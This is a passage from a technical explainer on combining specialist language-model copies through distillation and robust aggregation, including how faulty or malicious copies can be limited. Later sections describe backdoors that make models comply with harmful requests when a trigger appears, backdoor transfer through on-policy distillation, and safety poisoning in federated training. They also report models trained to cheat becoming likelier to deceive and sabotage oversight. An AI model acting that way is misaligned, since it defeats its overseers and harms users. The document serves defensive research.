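| Specialists | Five: software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding, general knowledge | Seven: tool use, professional work, software engineering, long documents and abstention, mathematics, code and science, chat | Two: an agentic expert and an alignment expert |
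| Student before MOPD | Fine-tuned on the experts' own work | The general model that the specialists also started from | Fine-tuned on both experts' training data and on answers from both |
| Choice of teacher | By domain | By domain | By type of task, sometimes at random |
| What each position compares | The two distributions, with less weight where the top choices differ | The probability of the one token the student chose | The probabilities of the whole vocabulary |

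Beam is the most relevant to preserving objectives because its student has to learn its skills from one expert and much of its behaviour from another. The agentic expert learned to reason, write code and use tools, while the alignment expert learned to converse, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Neither Beam nor Motif 3 used an outside reward during MOPD, so the teachers' probabilities were the only training signal.

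Motif's shortcut of scoring only the chosen token is noisy. The student in the earlier example gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while its teacher gives each 0.5, so the reverse KL is 0.64. Scoring only the chosen token gives a signal of −0.68 (log(0.5/0.99)) in 99 samples out of 100 and 3.91 (log(0.5/0.01)) in the other. These average to −0.64, the negative of the reverse KL, so the method is right on average, but only one sample in a hundred pushes the student directly towards the second answer. Reflection found that comparing the whole vocabulary took about as long as comparing single tokens.

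### How much of the specialists' skill survives

KwaiKAT and Motif Technologies compare their final models mainly with other companies' models, which doesn't show what the student lost. Reflection compares its student with both teachers. A dash means Reflection gives no score for that teacher on that test.

| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
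| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student roughly matches or beats the better teacher on all of these except DeepSWE. The table has no weight-merged model, so it can't show whether distillation was necessary. Three studies of smaller models include a weight-merged model: *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The figures are average scores across each study's domains.

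| | Shared start | Averaged weights | MOPD from the shared start | MOPD from averaged weights | Best specialist in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 24.9 | 26.7 | 30.2 | Not tested | 30.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | 70.1 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | 58.1 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 70.9 |

Averaging recovered 31% of the specialists' gain over their shared starting model in the first study, 24% in the second and 74% in the third. Averaging probably did well for Chang and colleagues because two of their five specialists had already trained on all the domains before specialising, and one of these scored 68.4. Liang and colleagues' specialists had long supervised training as well as reinforcement learning, and had moved far from their shared starting model. Basic MOPD recovered only 30% of their gain. The 73.4 in the table comes from a method that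 made several changes besides starting from the average.

*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that MOPD and Fisher merging optimise the same objective to second order, which offers an explanation of why distance matters so much. For a single weight θ, the KL divergence between a student and a nearby specialist at θₖ is about Fₖ(θ − θₖ)²/2, where Fₖ is the Fisher information on that specialist's prompts. If specialist k supervises a share pₖ of the prompts, the total divergence is lowest at the weights that Fisher merging gives with the shares pₖ as its coefficients. Merging therefore achieves most of what distillation would in one step when the specialists are close together, but the approximation fails when they are far apart, and the student then has to be trained.

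The same distance affects whether the student needs to write its own responses. Chang and colleagues cite Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, as finding that well-tuned training on the specialists' answers matched MOPD when text specialists shared a base model. With Liang and colleagues' distant specialists, training on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 11% of the gain. An owner should therefore try a merge and ordinary fine-tuning first, and use MOPD if they leave a large gap.

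### Mixing teachers pools their probabilities

For some tasks, Reflection picks the teacher at random. When the task is to follow instructions or answer questions about long documents, it picks either expert with equal probability for each response. On some tool-use data, it picks the agentic expert 60% of the time. The student's expected loss is then a weighted sum of reverse KLs, and we can work out exactly where that sum is lowest.

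Let p be the student's distribution over the next token, q₁, …, qₙ the teachers' distributions and w₁, …, wₙ their weights, which add up to one. Writing out the divergences gives

Σ wₖ KL(p‖qₖ) = Σ p(v) log p(v) − Σ p(v) log [q₁(v)^w₁ × … × qₙ(v)^wₙ],

where the sums on the right run over tokens v. The product in brackets is the geometric pool before rescaling. If Z is the total of that product over all tokens and G is the rescaled pool, the product equals Z × G(v), so

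Σ wₖ KL(p‖qₖ) = KL(p‖G) − log Z.

Z does not depend on the student p, and KL(p‖G) is zero only when p = G. Minimising a weighted sum of reverse KLs therefore trains the student towards the geometric pool G.

For forward KL, the weighted sum is a constant minus Σ [w₁q₁(v) + … + wₙqₙ(v)] log p(v). Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary language-model loss with the linear pool as the data distribution, so it is lowest when p is the linear pool. Abbas derived the two pools from KL divergence in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*.

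This result applies to each position separately. Xie and colleagues note that adding up the token losses along the student's responses gives the reverse KL for whole responses. But MOPD holds each response fixed while it updates the student, so the update doesn't account for how choosing one token can lead to a passage where the teachers disagree more.

### When one teacher's veto helps

The choice of pool matters most when one teacher gives an action almost no probability. Suppose a coding specialist gives a harmful action a probability of 0.5, a cautious specialist gives it 0.001, and the two have equal weights. The linear pool gives the action a probability of about 0.25. The geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 and about 0.001, and gives the action a probability of about 0.03.

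| Weight of the cautious specialist | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The geometric pool gives the cautious specialist close to a veto. Over 100 independent occasions, a model that takes the harmful action with a probability of 0.03 has about a 95% chance of taking it at least once, compared with about 10% for the cautious specialist alone. The cautious specialist alone should supervise prompts where refusal has to be reliable.

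The same arithmetic can remove knowledge. Suppose a medical specialist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct name of a rare drug, while a coding specialist that was never trained on the name assigns it 0.0001. The linear pool gives the name 0.45, and the geometric pool gives it 0.03. The geometric pool treats the coding specialist's low probability, which comes from a lack of training on the name, the same as the low probability in the harmful case, which came from training on that very point.

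Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that weighting specialists equally loses much of what they gained. The team gave three specialists equal weights at every token, which trains the student towards the specialists' geometric pool. On single-domain prompts, the student recovered 54% of the specialists' gain, compared with 94% when each prompt went to the specialist in its domain.

*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the veto deliberately. The teacher is the same model as the student but has seen the correct answer, so it favours some tokens that the question alone doesn't justify. The method trains the student towards a geometric pool of the two distributions, giving the student's own distribution more weight where the two disagree more. This suppresses tokens that only the teacher supports. It also kept the model's outputs more varied than ordinary self-distillation did and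 improved accuracy by up to 4.2%.

Dividing by the shared start's probabilities would distinguish ignorance from caution. Suppose the shared start gave the harmful action a probability of 0.5 and the drug name 0.0001, the same as the coding specialist does. In the multiplicative pool, the coding specialist's probabilities then cancel against the shared start's, leaving 0.001 for the harmful action and 0.9 for the drug name, so the pool keeps both the refusal and the fact. A weakness of this pool in any setting is that it counts twice whatever both specialists learned from the same data after the split. KwaiKAT, Motif Technologies and Reflection do not train towards this pool, although Chang and colleagues mention a method that distils each teacher's shift from its own base model.

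### Routing prompts to teachers

Routing avoids most of these compromises by giving one teacher all the weight. Every candidate token at a given position gets its probability from the same teacher, so the probabilities add up to one. This doesn't break the rule that an owner can't give each specialist more weight on the claims it knows best, because that rule applies to rival claims within one distribution. In the earlier example, such weights produced probabilities that added up to 1.32.

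The weights can change from one position to the next, because each position has its own distribution, but they can't depend on the candidate token. For example, a mathematics specialist can't set the probability of a digit while a coding specialist sets the probability of a bracket at the same position, because the probabilities might not sum to one. Rescaling would fix the sum, but the probability of the digit would then depend partly on the coding specialist.

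Problems arise when a prompt belongs to more than one domain. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request to derive a result, check it with code and return it in JSON, a structured data format. If the prompt is labeled "mathematics", the mathematics specialist also supervises the code and the formatting. In their tests, that specialist scored 41.2 on following instructions, slightly below the 41.7 of the model that all the specialists started from and well below the instruction-following specialist's 47.7.

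The gap can be more serious for behaviour. Beam's routing sends all coding and terminal tasks to the agentic expert and all safety prompts to the alignment expert. A harmful request in the middle of a coding task belongs to both groups. If it is labelled as coding in the training data, no part of the loss pulls the student towards the alignment expert's response.

Reflection tested for a related fault it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or another depending on cues in the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and behaved like the alignment expert only when the cues were stronger. An owner who wants the student to refuse harmful coding requests should include such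 requests in the training prompts and send them to the alignment expert.

Sun and colleagues' own solution, TrustMOPD, needs no domain labels. At each position, it measures how far each specialist's log probabilities have moved from those of the model they all started from, and uses this as a sign of how much the specialist has learned about that kind of text. Some specialists move further than others on every kind of text. Even on mathematics prompts, the coding specialist had moved by 6.33 on average and the mathematics specialist by only 4.08. TrustMOPD therefore divides each movement by that specialist's usual movement, raises the result to the seventh power and rescales the results into weights that add up to one. If three specialists have moved 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 times their usual amounts, their weights are about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.01.

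| Average score | Single-domain training prompts | Training prompts that mostly combine two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| One specialist per prompt, by label | 30.18 | Not tested |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04 | 30.41 |

TrustMOPD nearly matches correct labels where they exist and does much better than equal weights where they don't. But each of its benchmarks covered a single domain, so the scores don't show how well the student handles mixed requests. The size of a change also doesn't indicate whether the change was good, so a specialist with a backdoor or a firmly learned bad habit could receive a large weight.

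### Students that match the teacher and get worse

A falling distillation loss does not guarantee a better model. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The loss fell smoothly, but the student's answers to competition mathematics problems became very long and repetitive.

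| | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher gave high scores to overlong, repetitive responses from the student, even though it almost never wrote such text itself. This was possible because the student writes the text that the teacher scores. The teacher may have found the repetition so probable because the next token is easy to predict once a passage has started to repeat. A teacher's own answers are therefore not evidence of how reliably it will score another model's.

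Cui and colleagues tried two remedies. Leaving out responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by about three percentage points. Fine-tuning the student before distillation also reduced the collapse, because the student then produced fewer bad responses for the teacher to reward. KwaiKAT's fine-tuning on its experts' work serves a similar purpose. KwaiKAT also compares the student's and teacher's most probable tokens at each position, gives less weight to positions with little overlap, and ignores the rest of a response if the overlap stays low.

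In two runs that did improve the student, Cui and colleagues found that the original student, given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, could already solve every problem the distilled student could. Distillation made correct answers more frequent. These runs used one teacher and small models, but they suggest that a student needs some ability in every specialist's domain before MOPD begins.

When answers can be checked, the owner can also drop responses where the teacher's signal contradicts the result. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) average log(teacher's probability/student's probability) over the tokens of a response. A positive average means training would make the response more likely. They keep correct responses only if the average is at least zero, and incorrect ones only if it is at most zero.

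Suppose the student gave the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the teacher gave them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The logarithms of the teacher's probabilities divided by the student's are 0.18, 0.22 and −0.92, which average −0.17. Training on this response would discourage a correct answer, so the method drops it. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the filter raised average accuracy from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The filter can't help with tone, honesty or refusals unless someone has a reliable way to mark those responses right or wrong.

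### The starting point, each specialist's share and a frozen earlier self

Liang and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows how much of the specialists' gain the student recovered.

| Version | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Full method, before a final refinement stage | 91.3% |
| Start from the shared start instead of the averaged weights | 71.4% |
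| Score only the token the student chose | 72.6% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
| Average the loss over all tokens together | 60.7% |
| Leave out the frozen earlier self | 60.8% |

Averaging the weights first brings the student closer to all the specialists, so their scores are more useful from the start. Chang and colleagues found the same benefit. Before any distillation, their averaged model did as well as the shared starting model did after 200 updates. After 50 updates, a plain average did as well as a merge whose coefficients they had chosen through a compute-intensive search.

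The choice of prompts also shows that a lower loss does not always mean a better student. Liang and colleagues normally use prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the shared starting model does not. When they used random prompts instead, the student matched its teachers more closely but recovered less of their ability, probably because student and teacher already agreed on most of those prompts.

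Averaging over all tokens unintentionally changes the training objective by giving more weight to domains with longer responses. In this study, the average response had about 5,500 tokens for general reasoning and 1,100 for perception. With equal numbers of prompts, general reasoning would supply about 30% of the tokens across the six domains and perception 6%, although each should count for a sixth. Liang and colleagues instead average within each response, then within each specialist's prompts, then across specialists. Reflection averages over all tokens in a batch, so a long coding session counts for far more than a short conversation. The alignment expert's share of Beam's training may therefore be smaller than its share of the prompts.

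The frozen earlier self is a copy of the student, saved before distillation, that acts as one more teacher. For prompts sent to it, the loss penalises any change in how the student responds. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the student's divergence from the starting model levelled off at about 0.12 with this teacher and kept rising past 0.3 without it. They took the idea from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses an earlier checkpoint as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

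Their result shows that the frozen copy limits drift in the specialists' own domains, but it does not directly test whether the copy protects behaviour elsewhere, because all the prompts for it came from those domains. To protect behaviour that no specialist has trained on, an owner would have to collect prompts that bring it out, such as requests the model should refuse. Liang and colleagues used the averaged model as the frozen copy, which is a sensible choice for preserving skills, but if averaging has already weakened the refusals, the student will learn the weakened version. For those prompts, the shared starting model is the better teacher, provided that its behaviour was what the owner wanted.

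## Limiting the influence of faulty or malicious copies

The methods described so far assume that each copy accurately reports what it learned. But a hardware fault, corrupted data or an attacker who controls its machine can make a copy send arbitrary numbers. Computer scientists call such a copy Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Most defences give less weight to contributions that differ from the rest. This also reduces the influence of reliable copies that have learned something rare, so the owner has to decide how much rare knowledge to risk for better protection.

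### How one contribution can take over an average

Suppose four copies propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to a weight. A fifth copy can bring the average to any value, because the server divides its number by five but doesn't limit its size. The table compares the average with three alternatives. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The clipped mean starts from the previous round's result, here 1.0, and adds the average of the copies' differences from it, with each difference limited to 0.5 in either direction.

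| Situation | Proposed changes | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest and similar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One faulty copy | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 100 | 20.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| Two faulty copies | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100, 100 | 40.6 | 1.1 | 34.0 | 1.2 |
| All honest, one with new knowledge | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

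The trimmed mean fails against two faulty copies because it drops only one value from each end, so its user needs to know the maximum number of copies that could be faulty. When only one honest copy has learned something new, the median and the trimmed mean lose all of that knowledge, while the clipped mean keeps a little of it.

### What a robust aggregator guarantees

A robust aggregator is a rule whose result stays close to the average of the honest contributions. The definition in Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, covers n copies of which f may be faulty. A rule is robust with coefficient κ if, for every group of n − f copies,

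(distance from the result to the group's average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the group's members from that average).

The condition has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which copies are honest. The lowest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for one faulty copy in five.

In the example with one contribution of 100, the median meets this condition. If the copy that sent 100 is faulty, the honest average is 1.05, and the median's error of 0.05 is within the allowed error of about 0.06. But if that copy is honest and the one that sent 0.9 is faulty, the honest average is 25.8. The median is then off by 24.7 but still meets the condition, because the honest copies differ so much. The guarantee is therefore strong only when honest copies are similar.

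*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the coefficients that researchers have proved for common rules. The last column applies the paper's formulas to ten copies, one of them faulty, where the lowest possible κ is 0.125.

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes | Proved κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Drops the f largest and f smallest values of each weight and averages the rest | The owner knows an upper limit on f, and extreme values contain little information | 0.84 |
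| Median | Takes the middle value of each weight | Honest values lie evenly around their average | 5.1 |
| Krum | Picks the single contribution that is closest to its nearest neighbours | Honest contributions form the tightest cluster | 6.8 |
| Centred clipping | Shortens each contribution's difference from the last result to a set limit, then averages | The last result was roughly right, and the limit suits normal updates | 7.6 |

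These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't show which rules work best in practice. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) introduced centred clipping, which did best in almost all of the paper's image classification tests with 25 copies, usually five of them malicious.

The assumptions can fail even when every copy is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Each of 16 copies computed its gradient from one image at a time, so most gradients in a round came from the two most common digits. The median and Krum treated gradients from the other digits as outliers. Models trained with these two methods learned only the two common digits and reached 75% accuracy, which is those digits' share of the data. Centred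 clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

Attackers can also spread their influence over time. Small pushes in the same direction can stay within the normal noise of honest gradients in every round and still add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules that ignore which copy sent which contribution always leave some error in this situation, however long training lasts. Their remedy is for each copy to send a running average of its gradients:

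m ← (1 − β)g + βm,

where g is the new gradient. If β is 0.9, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, which reduces the variance of honest noise at least tenfold. A persistent push does not average out, so it becomes easier to detect. This works only if the same copies are faulty throughout. If different copies could be faulty in each round, no method would converge to the optimum.

### Why rare knowledge can look like an attack

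Suppose a weight matters only for a rare task. From their own data, copy A reports that the best value for the weight is 10, and copy D reports −10. Copies B and C have no data on the task and propose no change. If D is faulty, the right value is 10, and if A is faulty, it is −10. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any value it chooses is wrong by at least 10 in one of them. The reported values could be any distance apart, so the possible error has no limit.

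Allouah and colleagues use this kind of example to prove how many faulty copies any method can tolerate. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. At any weights, the average squared distance of the honest copies' gradients from their mean must be at most

G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)².

G² allows for disagreement that remains at the optimum, where the mean gradient is zero, and B² for disagreement that grows as the model moves away from the optimum. For example, copies with the losses (w − 1)² and (w − 5)² have gradients that always differ by 8, so each is 4 away from the mean. G² is therefore 16 and B² is 0.

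In the rare-task example, the three honest copies have gradients of g, 0 and 0. Their mean is g/3, and their average squared distance from it is 2g²/9. This is twice the square of the mean, so B² is 2.

The breakdown point is the fraction of faulty copies at which no method can guarantee any limit on the error. Allouah and colleagues prove that it is

1/(2 + B²).

If B² is 0, the breakdown point is 1/2, the limit that earlier work had assumed. If B² is 2, it is 1/4, or one faulty copy in four, as in the example. More generally, if only one of k honest copies has data on a task, B² is k − 1 and the breakdown point is 1/(k + 1). A single faulty copy is then enough to make the result for that task unreliable, however many other honest copies there are.

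Even below the breakdown point, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

With 20 copies and a B² of 2, the fraction is 1/16 for one faulty copy and 1 for four, so the error is 16 times as large with four. With five faulty copies, a quarter of the total, the denominator is zero.

Allouah and colleagues also tested a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest copies each had images of only one digit, and between one and nine faulty copies sent misleading gradients. The researchers replaced each contribution with an average of its nearest neighbours to make the rules more robust, then applied the trimmed mean, Krum or one of two kinds of median. All four rules consistently failed once more than a quarter of the copies were faulty. This would match a B² of about 2, although B is hard to measure precisely for this task. The rules may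 also fail before the theoretical limit, because none is known to have the lowest possible κ.

Shi and colleagues extend the lower bound on the remaining error to noisy gradients. They assume that B is 0 and write ζ for G. With the worst rule for a given κ, the length of the final gradient is at least proportional to √κ × ζ, however long training lasts. They also cite a 2022 bound, proportional to √δ × ζ, for the best rule that does not depend on which copy sent what. Here δ is the fraction of copies that are faulty. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% therefore lowers the minimum error by only about two thirds, whereas halving ζ halves it. An owner may gain more by comparing copies only with others that do similar work than by removing a few more faulty ones.

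### Damage that averages do not show

A copy that sends 100 instead of 1 makes the whole model worse, so its owner will probably notice. A backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, is much harder to notice. If one test prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, failing on every such prompt lowers average accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that backdoor updates can also be statistically similar to honest ones, so methods that look for outliers miss them. A robust aggregator limits how far the result can be from the average of the honest updates, but a small change in the weights may still change a few responses.

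The usual measurements can also miss a general loss of safety. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated ten copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that trained adapters on their own data, which for the malicious copies consisted of harmful examples. The safety score in the table is a percentage, calculated by pattern matching on the model's responses to harmful requests. The helpfulness score is out of ten.

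| Malicious copies | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 3.18 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 3.34 |

An owner who looked only at helpfulness would have thought that the malicious copies improved the model.

With 30% malicious copies, the trimmed mean gave a safety score of 51.5, no better than plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the contributions that Krum ranks highest, gave 60.2. When the honest copies had a different set of conversations, Multi-Krum scored 46.0, slightly worse than the 49.4 from plain averaging.

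Part of the reason may be that the server used only three of the ten copies in each round. If three of the ten are malicious, they will outnumber the honest copies among those used in about 18% of rounds, and a rule that relies on an honest majority cannot work in those rounds. An owner who samples copies should therefore check what fraction of the copies could be faulty in each round, not just in the whole group.

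Tao and colleagues propose Safe-FedLLM, a defence that uses a linear classifier to estimate from a copy's adapter update whether the copy trained on harmful data, and gives suspicious copies less weight. The classifier becomes less accurate as the main model changes, so in one variant each copy also trains a second adapter, used only for detection, that always starts from the same point. This variant raised the safety score from 51.7 to 91.9, about the same as the score with no malicious copies.

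These results are probably optimistic. Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled updates from the same attack datasets they used to test it, though on different examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar attack. The variant with a second adapter also depends on each suspected copy to train that adapter honestly.

### Looking for too much agreement

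Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, look for suspicious agreement instead of outliers. Malicious copies that share a goal tend to send similar updates, while honest copies with different data send more varied ones. FedGraph works in three steps:

1. The server compares the directions of the copies' updates and links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. It describes each copy by its position in the resulting network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the rest.
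3. It groups copies with similar positions and excludes those outside the majority group.

In the experiments, up to four of ten copies were malicious. The table shows how often five kinds of backdoor succeeded on a LLaMA model when the trigger was present.

| Goal of the backdoor | Plain averaging | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Negative responses | 44–92% | 0% |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 40–91% | 0–18% |
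| Compliance with harmful requests | 43–57% | 1–21% |
| Misclassification of text | 67–74% | 37–46% |

For misclassification, the remaining rates are close to those without the trigger, so they may reflect ordinary errors. In the tests with negative responses, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious copies and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. Two earlier defences, FLAME and FreqFed, detected 16% and 23% of malicious copies and wrongly excluded about half of the honest ones. Removing so many honest contributions can give the remaining malicious ones more influence than they would have under plain averaging.

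FedGraph was less reliable when the copies' data differed most, catching 85% of malicious copies on average and only 56% for one of the backdoors. Its main signal is the resemblance between malicious copies, so that signal should also be weaker when there is only one. Honest copies that share a rare speciality, such as two hospitals that treat the same uncommon disease, might be mistaken for malicious copies working together.

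The evidence that FedGraph preserves useful skills is weak. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 for the model defended by FedGraph and more than 255,000 for the one trained by plain averaging. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and both numbers are far higher than is normal for a working language model of this size on ordinary text.

### Harmful data on honest copies

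Honest copies can also damage a model if their users' data contain harmful material. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with ten copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and data in which 40% of the prompts were harmful. Their defence, FedDetox, puts a small classifier on each device to flag unsafe prompts. For flagged prompts, the copy trains to prefer a standard refusal over the original harmful response.

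| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% | 46.9% |
| After training without a filter | 30.8% | 33.9% |
| After training with FedDetox | 14.0% | 38.9% |

When the copies only discarded the flagged examples, 25.6% of harmful requests still succeeded. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on refusals. FedDetox restored less of the lost truthfulness. Truthfulness would have been 45.8% after training on harmless data alone. FedDetox also does not protect against a malicious copy, which can skip the filter.

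### Teachers with a hidden backdoor

Distillation trains a student on the copies' outputs instead of combining their weights, but this does not remove backdoors. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can acquire a teacher's backdoor even when nobody gives it examples of the harmful behaviour. The teacher's probabilities change when the trigger is present, and the student learns to reproduce that change. Removing harmful responses from the student's own output did not prevent this. The backdoor also transferred more strongly when the student trained on its own responses than when it trained on fixed ones.

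Ordinary safety tests may not reveal a backdoor. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) distilled student models from teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The students acquired the backdoor, but when the trigger was absent they behaved more safely than before distillation.

Fu and colleagues tested a defence that rewords unusual parts of each prompt and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from those for the reworded prompt. With 3-billion-parameter models, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 89% to 15%, while fine-tuning on clean data reduced it only to 55%. The defence assumes that the trigger consists of uncommon words, so it might miss one that depends on the topic or the wider context.

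Luo and colleagues instead limited how strongly the teacher's score for any one token could change the student. This needs no assumption about the trigger, but it did not reliably prevent the transfer and only delayed it in some settings.

These findings matter for MOPD because it routes each domain's prompts to a single specialist. A clean second teacher with a near-veto over harmful responses might block a backdoor, but neither study tested this. Since mixing teachers can also reduce skill, an owner could use the second teacher only for prompts where a harmful response would be serious.

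### Keeping rare knowledge without trusting every copy

Discarding outliers makes sense when all the copies draw on the same data. Copies that are working properly should then make similar contributions, so discarding one loses little. When the copies have different tasks, discarding outliers can remove what the owner hoped to combine. The owner then needs to know more about each contribution than how much it differs from the others.

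**Signed provenance** records where a contribution came from. A digital signature shows which copy sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way. The signed record can also list the weights the copy started from and the data it used. If the owner registers every copy in advance, one attacker cannot pose as many copies, which Karimireddy and colleagues identify as a risk. The owner can also use the record to find everything a copy contributed if that copy later proves faulty. However, a valid signature does not show that the data were good. The honest copies in the FedDetox experiment, for example, could have truthfully signed their harmful updates.

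The owner can use **trusted reference data** to decide between copies A and D. A few checked examples of the rare task will show whether a weight of 10 or −10 gives the lower loss, which no aggregation rule can determine from the contributions alone. The owner should test each update on its own domain and on requests that the model must refuse. These tests work only for tasks that the reference data cover, and they won't reveal a backdoor unless the data contain its trigger.

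**Caps on influence** limit the damage when the other checks miss a faulty or malicious copy. If ten copies take part and the clipping limit is τ, one copy can move the result by at most τ/10 per round. Over 100 rounds, it could move the result by up to 10τ if the other copies' updates did not counteract it. The cap therefore slows a persistent attacker but does not stop it, and it slows an honest specialist just as much. In a one-off merge, the owner can limit the length of each task vector but has no earlier rounds for judging whether a copy behaves consistently.

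The owner should also calculate any number that determines a copy's share of the merged model, rather than let the copy report it. In Fisher merging, for example, a copy that overstates its Fisher information can dominate the result. Suppose a parameter has a value of 1 and a Fisher information of 1 in each of four copies, while a fifth copy has a value of 6 and reports a Fisher information of 96. Fisher merging sets the parameter to 5.8, while a plain average would set it to 2. The same problem arises in federated averaging if copies report their own numbers of examples.

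Limiting how extreme each report can be does for pooled probabilities what a cap does elsewhere. If four copies give a claim a probability of 0.5 and a fifth gives it 0.000001, an equally weighted geometric pool gives 0.06. Raising the fifth report to a minimum of 0.01 changes the result to 0.29. The minimum also weakens a justified veto, so the owner should set it much lower for harmful actions than for ordinary facts.

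When a contribution looks unusual, the owner should first check its signature and data record, then test it on trusted examples. If it improves performance in its own domain and leaves refusals intact, the owner can include it with a cap on its influence. If no trusted examples exist for that domain, keeping the copy as a separate model is safer until someone can collect them.

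## How a changed objective spreads from one copy to the whole

A copy's own training may be enough to change its behavioural objective, without an attack or a hardware fault. Whether the change reaches the combined model depends on how many copies changed in the same way and on how the owner combines them.

### How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect mostly disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The experiments with wrong mathematics answers described earlier are a later example.

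Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions for each and generated correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment on unrelated test questions, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more on average. Training on correct answers did not cause it. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks made them more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, but did not make them broadly malicious.

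In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model classified as coherent but misaligned.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
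|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

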